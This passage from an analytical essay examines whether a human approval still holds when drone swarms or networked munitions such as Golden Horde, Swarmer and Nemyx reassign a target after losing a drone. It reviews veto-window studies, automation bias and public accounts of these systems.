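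The review calls veto dangerous in military command, though, and cites the US Army's Patriot air-defence system. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's solution. The batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The short time was only one of the causes, as the displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators said they lacked training. The Patriot was defending against what its software classified as incoming threats. A window that short is usually harder to justify when a reassigned drone is attacking a parked launcher.

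In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the software armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the operator intervened within 30 seconds. Even in that version, problems that operators failed to notice cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36%. Across all versions, the average unnoticed problem lasted almost nine times as long as the veto window. The comparison is rough because a warning box announced each chance to veto, while many of the other problems had no such warning. Even so, 30 seconds without a veto is poor evidence that anyone considered the strike.

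On the attack view, an expired veto window shouldn't count as a new decision unless there is some sign that a person looked at the new target. On the target view, the veto is an extra safeguard because the strike is already approved.

Some designers would switch between methods according to the time available. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) describes swarms in which a person normally decides how much freedom the machines have, but the software decides under special circumstances such as hard time limits. The paper discusses swarms in general, including search and rescue, where a late decision can be worse than an imperfect one. In strikes, this rule would give the software the most freedom when the person has the least chance to check it. That is reasonable for swapping identical drones, but much less so for a change of warhead.

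### Redirecting Tomahawk missiles

The research closest to reassignment comes from the early 2000s, when the US Navy was developing the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers could redirect after launch. Earlier versions flew to the target set before launch. The Navy needed to know how many of the new missiles one person could handle.

Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* describes a study in which 42 Navy personnel used a two-screen simulator. One screen showed missiles and targets on a map. The other had a table for deciding which missile to redirect and a chat window for messages from superiors. Performance fell as the scenarios became more complex and the number of missiles rose.

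Some of the chat messages resembled the question that losing a drone would raise. One asked which missile the operator would send if a particular target needed one as soon as possible. Cummings used these messages to measure spare attention, and repeatedly told participants that redirecting missiles was their top priority and chat their lowest.

Many participants still answered the chat first. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still replying to messages ten seconds after an alert that a missile needed redirecting. They scored somewhat worse overall, but the correlation between chattiness and performance was −0.29, which accounts for only about 9% of the differences between people. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because the experiment wasn't designed to test it. An urgent re-approval request can sit unread beside trivial messages in the same way, so sorting the queue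 by time left works only if the operator follows that order.

The number of missiles one operator can handle before performance falls is uncertain. A 2007 review by Cummings and colleagues reports an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain that put the limit at 12, provided the missiles fly themselves and the operator makes only mission-level decisions. But Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested 42 university students with 8, 12 or 16 missiles and failed to confirm earlier estimates of the load, though the decision matrix did help. Students may differ from Navy personnel, so this result doesn't refute the figure of 12, but it makes that figure a weak basis for deciding how large a swarm one person can supervise.

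The time a person has to judge each request depends on how many requests arrive together, not on how many weapons they supervise. Someone with 12 missiles that all fly as planned has nothing to approve, while someone with five drones may have to judge several replacements in the same minute.

None of these experiments tested a second approval after a loss. The Tomahawk operators themselves chose which missiles to redirect as orders and the combat situation changed. An operator whose swarm proposes a replacement has an easier task, because the software has already found one, but is also more likely to accept it without checking.

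### Whether the second answer adds judgement

This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's output without checking it. It occurs when a person must approve an action as well as when they can only veto it. In an experiment by Dunlap and colleagues, described in the 2007 review, operators could accept or reject attack plans that the drones proposed, or substitute their own. They got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and with more automation they attacked more objects that weren't targets.

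Training does not fully prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and finds that the interface contributes to the bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* raises the moral concern that a system could erode accountability by weakening users' sense that they are responsible for a decision. Longo describes how oversight rules can end up as prompts on a screen, leaving operators formally responsible but with little practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

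Suppose a swarm proposes 100 reassignments, and a careful reviewer would refuse ten of them. A hurried operator refuses two of those ten, and also three of the 90 good ones. Asking the operator again has then prevented two bad strikes and three good ones. With more time and up-to-date information, the operator might refuse eight of the ten. In both cases the operator gave a fresh approval to every strike that went ahead, and a log of approvals would look much the same.

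An armed force could test whether its operators catch bad reassignments by mixing deliberately bad ones into training exercises, giving people 5, 20 or 60 seconds to decide, and counting how many good and bad ones they refuse. If they refuse bad proposals hardly more often than good ones at 20 seconds, a 20-second approval adds little. The force would then have to give operators more time, ask them fewer questions, or decide more before launch.

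What the operator sees matters as well as the time available. Cummings and Mitchell note that people need time to rebuild their picture of a problem after working on something else, though they couldn't separate this from the rest of the decision time. An officer who approved the first strike on the launcher may recall that the school was the main worry, while a colleague on the next shift would have to work that out from the file. Showing only what has changed would help both.

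In the worked example, that would be the arrival time, the direction and the warhead. If staff had prepared the estimates, the software could add the rise in expected casualties. A message that short might get through a poor link, and an operator could use it to refuse the strike within seconds. Approving the strike responsibly would take longer, because the operator would need a current view of the school to know whether the children were still outside.

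## What existing swarms and networked munitions do after a loss

Published descriptions of swarms that carry out strikes don't mention messages of that kind. In most of them, a person approves a target or an area and software picks the drones, which comes closest to the view that approval belongs to the target. The US Air Force's Golden Horde bombs also carried limits that planners loaded before launch, a form of conditional approval. The view that each changed strike needs its own decision has the least support in existing designs, although one Ukrainian system is compatible with it.

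The evidence varies in quality. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) published accounts of Golden Horde's flight tests, but most public information about Ukrainian and Russian swarms comes from journalists, who often rely on the manufacturers.

| System | What a person decides | What happens when a drone or bomb drops out | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Horde (US) | Known targets, zone, priorities and permitted plays | Preloaded plays apply | Official accounts and a press interview |
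| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Target or search area | Drones adapt to a low battery; nothing specific on combat losses | Press reports and maker's claims |
| Nemyx (US) | Target | Another drone takes over automatically | Maker's claim |
| V2U (Russia) | Not stated | The next drone takes over a missed target | Press report |
| Lockheed Martin's demonstration (US) | Which new plan to use | A second drone takes over once the operator chooses | Maker's demonstration, with no strike |

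### What Golden Horde's planners loaded

In 2020 Norma Taylor, Golden Horde's programme manager, told Military Times that the zones and priorities planners load would let a weapon switch targets. If it found a higher-priority target inside its zone, even one the planners hadn't known about, it would have "permission to change your assignment".

Taylor was talking about a better target, but the same article describes the playbook as a set of algorithms for responding to changes such as a new threat or the destruction of some of the weapons. AFRL writes only that the bombs can defeat targets "while resisting attrition". Neither account explains what a surviving bomb does after a loss. The obvious response is to send it to the most important target that no longer has a weapon, as the missiles in MBDA's simulation do.

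If Golden Horde's playbook included such a play, a person approved both the target and the substitution before launch. That is a better basis for carry-over than a formula the operator never considered. But the planner approved the play without knowing which bomb would be lost or when, so the limits loaded with it matter a great deal. The public accounts mention limits on place, priority and time of arrival, but none on direction of approach or expected civilian harm, so a replacement that struck beside a school might have satisfied every published limit. All the bombs in the tests were the same type, so at least a substitution would not have brought in a heavier weapon.

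Taylor's account is hard to reconcile with AFRL's statement that the bombs engage only targets, or specific target groups, that a person selected during planning. Planners can't have selected an object they didn't know about, except as part of a group, such as all the radars in the zone. AFRL made its statement in 2021, two years before Directive 3000.09 limited specific target groups to discrete groups. Under the current definition, a bomb that diverted to an unlisted radar would probably count as selecting its own target.

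In an explainer on collaborative weapons, the manufacturer BAE Systems gives the example of twelve bombs launched at one location, four of which go to a newly identified target instead. BAE says that rules of engagement confine the weapons to actions that people have decided on, but for those four bombs this is true only in the sense that a person wrote the rules.

Golden Horde's original purpose included reassigning weapons after a success. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRL's New Goal* (2019), Brigadier General Anthony Genatempo, who was then responsible for the Air Force's weapons programmes, contrasted it with the 2018 strikes on Syria, in which each missile had a set time, route and target. He imagined sending four weapons to one target, with two of them four minutes behind the others as insurance. If the first two destroyed the target, the later two could go to "Target B".

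Genatempo considered four minutes long enough for the weapons to change course. That would also be enough time to ask a person over a working radio link, but he didn't mention asking anyone.

### Three flight tests in 2020 and 2021

On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two Small Diameter Bombs fitted with radios and extra processors (AFRL, 2021). *Golden Horde Program drops 1st Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* (McRell, 2021), an article from the squadron that flew the test, gives the date as 13 December and the location as White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The bombs made contact with each other and detected a satellite navigation jammer. Under their rules of engagement the jammer was not the highest-priority target, so together they identified the two targets that ranked highest. An improper software load then kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system,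 and the bombs hit a failsafe location instead.

So the fallback was a strike on a preset place. These glide bombs have no engine, so they can't circle or fly home. If a strike is called off, the bomb still has to come down somewhere harmless, and a planner must choose that place and check who might be there. If one fault affects a whole salvo, all the bombs may land at the fallback location, as both did in this test, so a harm estimate based on a single warhead would be too low. AFRL doesn't say what stood there or how planners had chosen the location.

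The test is only indirect evidence of what happens when the rules leave no permitted target, because the bombs had found two. AFRL's fact sheet says that the rules cover that case but not what they tell the bombs to do. The fault also shows that a bomb may not strike the target its software chose. A log of the bombs' shared decisions would presumably have listed two targets that neither bomb flew to, so anyone investigating a reassigned strike would also need records from the navigation system.

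The second test, on 19 February 2021, used four bombs. AFRL reported that its engineers had fixed the software problem. This time the bombs identified a "pop-up" target, one that appears during the mission, then assigned themselves to several targets and struck them at coordinated times. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the Air Force did not discuss what the targets were, so outsiders can't tell whether the pop-up target was already on the planners' approved list or the bombs added it.

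AFRL (2021) reported that in the last test, on 25 May 2021, two F-16s released six bombs at White Sands, four from one aircraft and two from the other. A ground station directed the bombs in flight to a new high-priority target. Two bombs attacked a single target simultaneously, and two others made a coordinated attack on two targets.

The message from the ground shows that a person outside the swarm can send it a new decision after launch. AFRL describes only an order sent to the bombs, not a request for permission from them, though the same radio network could presumably carry one. The mixed launch also complicates the target view, under which a replacement must come from the force that the approval covered. Bombs from two aircraft shared one network, so software could in principle have replaced a bomb from the first aircraft with one from the second. The original approval would cover that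 replacement only if it applied to all six bombs as one force.

The Golden Horde tests demonstrated most of the steps that reassignment needs, including communication, self-assignment and a coordinated attack, but AFRL's accounts don't mention a bomb lost in flight. AFRL said after the first test that it had no plans to put the technology into the Small Diameter Bomb. It later cancelled the planned flights with decoy missiles and moved the work to the Colosseum, a simulation environment. Golden Horde is good evidence that designers can build preloaded limits into such weapons, but it doesn't show how those limits would work in a war.

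### Swarmer's drones in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces have used swarms in combat, with software from the company Swarmer. The Wall Street Journal reported on them in September 2025. Cherevko (2025) relays that report in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*, where the company says that its drones set the order of attack themselves and adapt when, for example, one runs low on battery.

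This example is the closest Swarmer's published claims come to describing the loss of a drone. A drone with a weak battery can warn the others before it leaves, but one that has been shot down goes silent. Software that handles the first case might handle the second in the same way, but the company's example doesn't show that it would.

*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a typical mission with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, each of which may carry up to 25 small bombs. The operator sets a zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video, and can abort the mission. The software then determines when each bomber acts, based on its distance to the target, remaining battery and munitions. The bombers keep attacking until they detect that the target has been destroyed.

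That last rule matters most for reassignment. If the first bomber fails to destroy the target, the second presumably continues the attack without a new order. The approval then lasts until the target is destroyed or the operator aborts, even if the surroundings have changed. This is the target view with an operator veto, and it resembles General Clark's explanation of the second bomb at Grdelica.

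The veto may also be slow. According to the same article, the operator can transmit to the swarm only once a minute, to limit the enemy's chances of interfering. Suppose the contacts come exactly a minute apart, the strike can be aborted until 20 seconds before impact, and someone walks up to the target 50 seconds before impact. The operator then has only a one in two chance of a contact in the remaining 30 seconds, even if they notice the person and react instantly.

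Losing the reconnaissance drone could be worse than losing a bomber, since the operator uses its video to choose targets. A typical mission has only one such drone. Without it, the surviving bombers might still know where the target was, but the operator could no longer see who was near it. None of the accounts describes what the swarm does then. Such losses are probably not rare, because the drones can't evade fire.

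The accounts disagree about when the operator gives approval. According to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, says that the operator sends the drones a search area at the start of the mission and a command to attack the target once they detect it. DeepLearning.AI reports that the operator orders strikes on targets seen in the video. The two accounts may describe different missions. If the command comes at the start, the operator has approved an area and perhaps a kind of target, but no particular object, so there is no approval of a particular target to carry over when one bomber replaces another. If the command follows the video, the operator has approved a particular target, and the question of carry-over is the same as for the launcher in the worked example.

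Sources attribute the best-known remark about the system to two different people. DeepLearning.AI credits "You set the target and they do the rest" to a Ukrainian officer whose unit has used the software more than 100 times. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* attributes a nearly identical sentence to Kupriienko, who sells the product. The remark would be a user's account of combat only if it came from the officer. Neither version covers what happens when a drone is shot down.

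In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an outside assessment published in June 2025, analysts at the Institute for the Study of War found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally needed some communication with one. They doubted that the software could adapt to battlefield conditions without human help. Their doubts apply more to checking the target on arrival than to assigning drones to targets, which is a calculation over a short list. A swarm could therefore be capable of sending a second drone even if that drone was poor at confirming that it had found the right vehicle.

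### Drones that take over a target automatically

The clearest public statement about reassignment after a loss comes from Lorenz Meier, who runs the American drone-software company Auterion. In *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (The Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from The Economist), he says Auterion's Nemyx software makes drones attack targets in order of priority, and that when the swarm loses a drone, another automatically takes over the lost drone's target. The article adds that this function may already be in use in Ukraine.

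"Automatically" most naturally means that nobody is asked to approve the change, though it could mean that the software proposes it and a person accepts. The first reading fits the article's description of an operator who selects a target and leaves the rest to the software. That description refers to a video of several small drones hitting targets in quick succession, which the US government released in January 2026 under a programme called Swarm Forge. A substitution between identical drones that strike seconds apart would change little, but Meier's claim doesn't cover what Nemyx does when the replacement is late, comes from another direction or carries a different warhead.

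Russia's V2U attack drones seem to coordinate by sight. According to The Straits Times, each drone's wings have a different colour that marks its place in the queue. A red drone might go for the most important target and an orange one for the next. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the first one's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it may follow.

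One mistaken observation can therefore change many pairings. Suppose six drones are heading for six targets and the third drone loses sight of the second, which is still flying. The third drone switches to the second target, the fourth to the third, the fifth to the fourth and the sixth to the fifth. Two drones then attack the second target and none attacks the sixth. Four of the six planned pairings have changed, although the swarm has lost no drones. If someone had approved the strikes because particular drones would arrive at particular times, four of those approvals would be based on facts that were no longer true.

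The article doesn't specify a person's role in choosing the V2U's targets. It also mentions an older, simpler arrangement in Britain's Brimstone missile, in service for more than 20 years, where the first missile of a salvo attacks the highest-priority target and the second attacks the next. The article doesn't describe one Brimstone taking over from another that defenders have shot down.

A demonstration by the American company Shield AI went further in removing the operator, though the published account doesn't mention any losses. RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ впервые управлял боевыми дронами в системе роя* (June 2026), which cites the website Defence Blog, reports that the company's Hivemind software flew two different types of drone together in Oklahoma. Operators loaded only a general mission plan, and the software then recalculated routes and moved targets from one drone to another in flight without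 human intervention. A larger drone relayed radio signals between the ground station and the attack drones, so for at least part of the test the designers had a link that could have carried an approval request to a person, but they didn't use it for that. The report is a third-hand version of the maker's own account, so it is better evidence of what the company wants customers to expect than of how the software performs in combat.

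### Systems that keep a person in the decision

Some designs put a human decision closer to the strike. Pasika, from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, flies drones to a chosen area where, according to The Straits Times, they circle and exchange data until someone instructs them to strike targets the operator has identified. If defenders shoot down a drone while the group is still waiting, no approval needs to carry over, because the operator hasn't yet ordered a strike. If they shoot one down after the order, the operator could presumably pick another from those still circling, which would be a new decision. Pasika is thus compatible with the attack view. The article doesn't explain whether the operator or software chooses the drone.

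Rostec, Russia's state-owned arms group, puts the human decision between detection and attack. Infostart's *Újfajta halálosztóval rukkoltak elő az oroszok* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the Russian news agency TASS, describes firing-range tests in which the first drone to detect a target sent the data to the others. An operator confirmed the target, and the whole group then acted on it. The makers claim one soldier can control ten munitions this way. The software assigns tasks and sets the order of impact.

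Here the operator confirms the target, not each drone, much as in a salvo, so the judgement of expected harm should assume that all ten drones arrive. Rostec's reported claims don't cover what happens when a drone drops out or moves to a different target.

The strongest evidence of a person confirming a replacement comes from Lockheed Martin's 2025 demonstration, in which an operator chose among the software's plans after one drone had a fuel problem. iHLS's *No Need to Panic* identifies that drone as a Stalker XE, a light surveillance aircraft, and the second aircraft as an Alta X.

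The two aircraft were different models with different endurance and sensors, so the operator was also choosing between different capabilities. This is the same kind of choice as one between a light warhead and a heavier one. iHLS doesn't say whether the screen showed the operator how the replacement differed. A fuel problem also gives more warning than a missile hit, and no enemy was trying to cut the radio link during the demonstration. The demonstration shows that asking a person is technically simple in good conditions, which supporters of the target view don't dispute.

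### What the public record leaves out

The most important unknown about the systems used in the war in Ukraine is whether operators learn of a reassignment before the strike. Meier's word "automatically" and Swarmer's description of drones that adapt both suggest that operators don't have to approve the reassignment, but neither rules out a notice on the screen or a chance to object. The answer could differ between units using the same software, if commanders can change the settings.

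None of these accounts includes a count of reassigned strikes. The unit that used Swarmer's software more than 100 times may have had many. In an invented example, if it flew 100 missions with two bombers each, and each bomber had an independent 10% chance of being shot down before it attacked, the chance of losing exactly one would be 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A single bomber would then have been left to complete the mission about 18 times. That number would rise with the loss rate up to 50%, but the public accounts don't include a loss rate.

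They don't mention an investigation of a reassigned strike either. Outsiders may find such strikes hard to recognise. Wreckage can show which model of drone hit a building, and video may show its direction, but neither shows that software had first assigned the target to another drone. Only the mission plan and the swarm's logs could show that, and armed forces rarely release either. Journalists may have reported on reassigned strikes without knowing it.

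Israel's use of a drone swarm in Gaza in 2021, which The Straits Times calls the first in combat, is even less well documented. The newspaper reports that the swarm tracked down Hamas groups firing rockets, but that it is unclear how the drones communicated. Without that information, nobody outside the Israeli forces can establish whether one drone could have taken over another's target.
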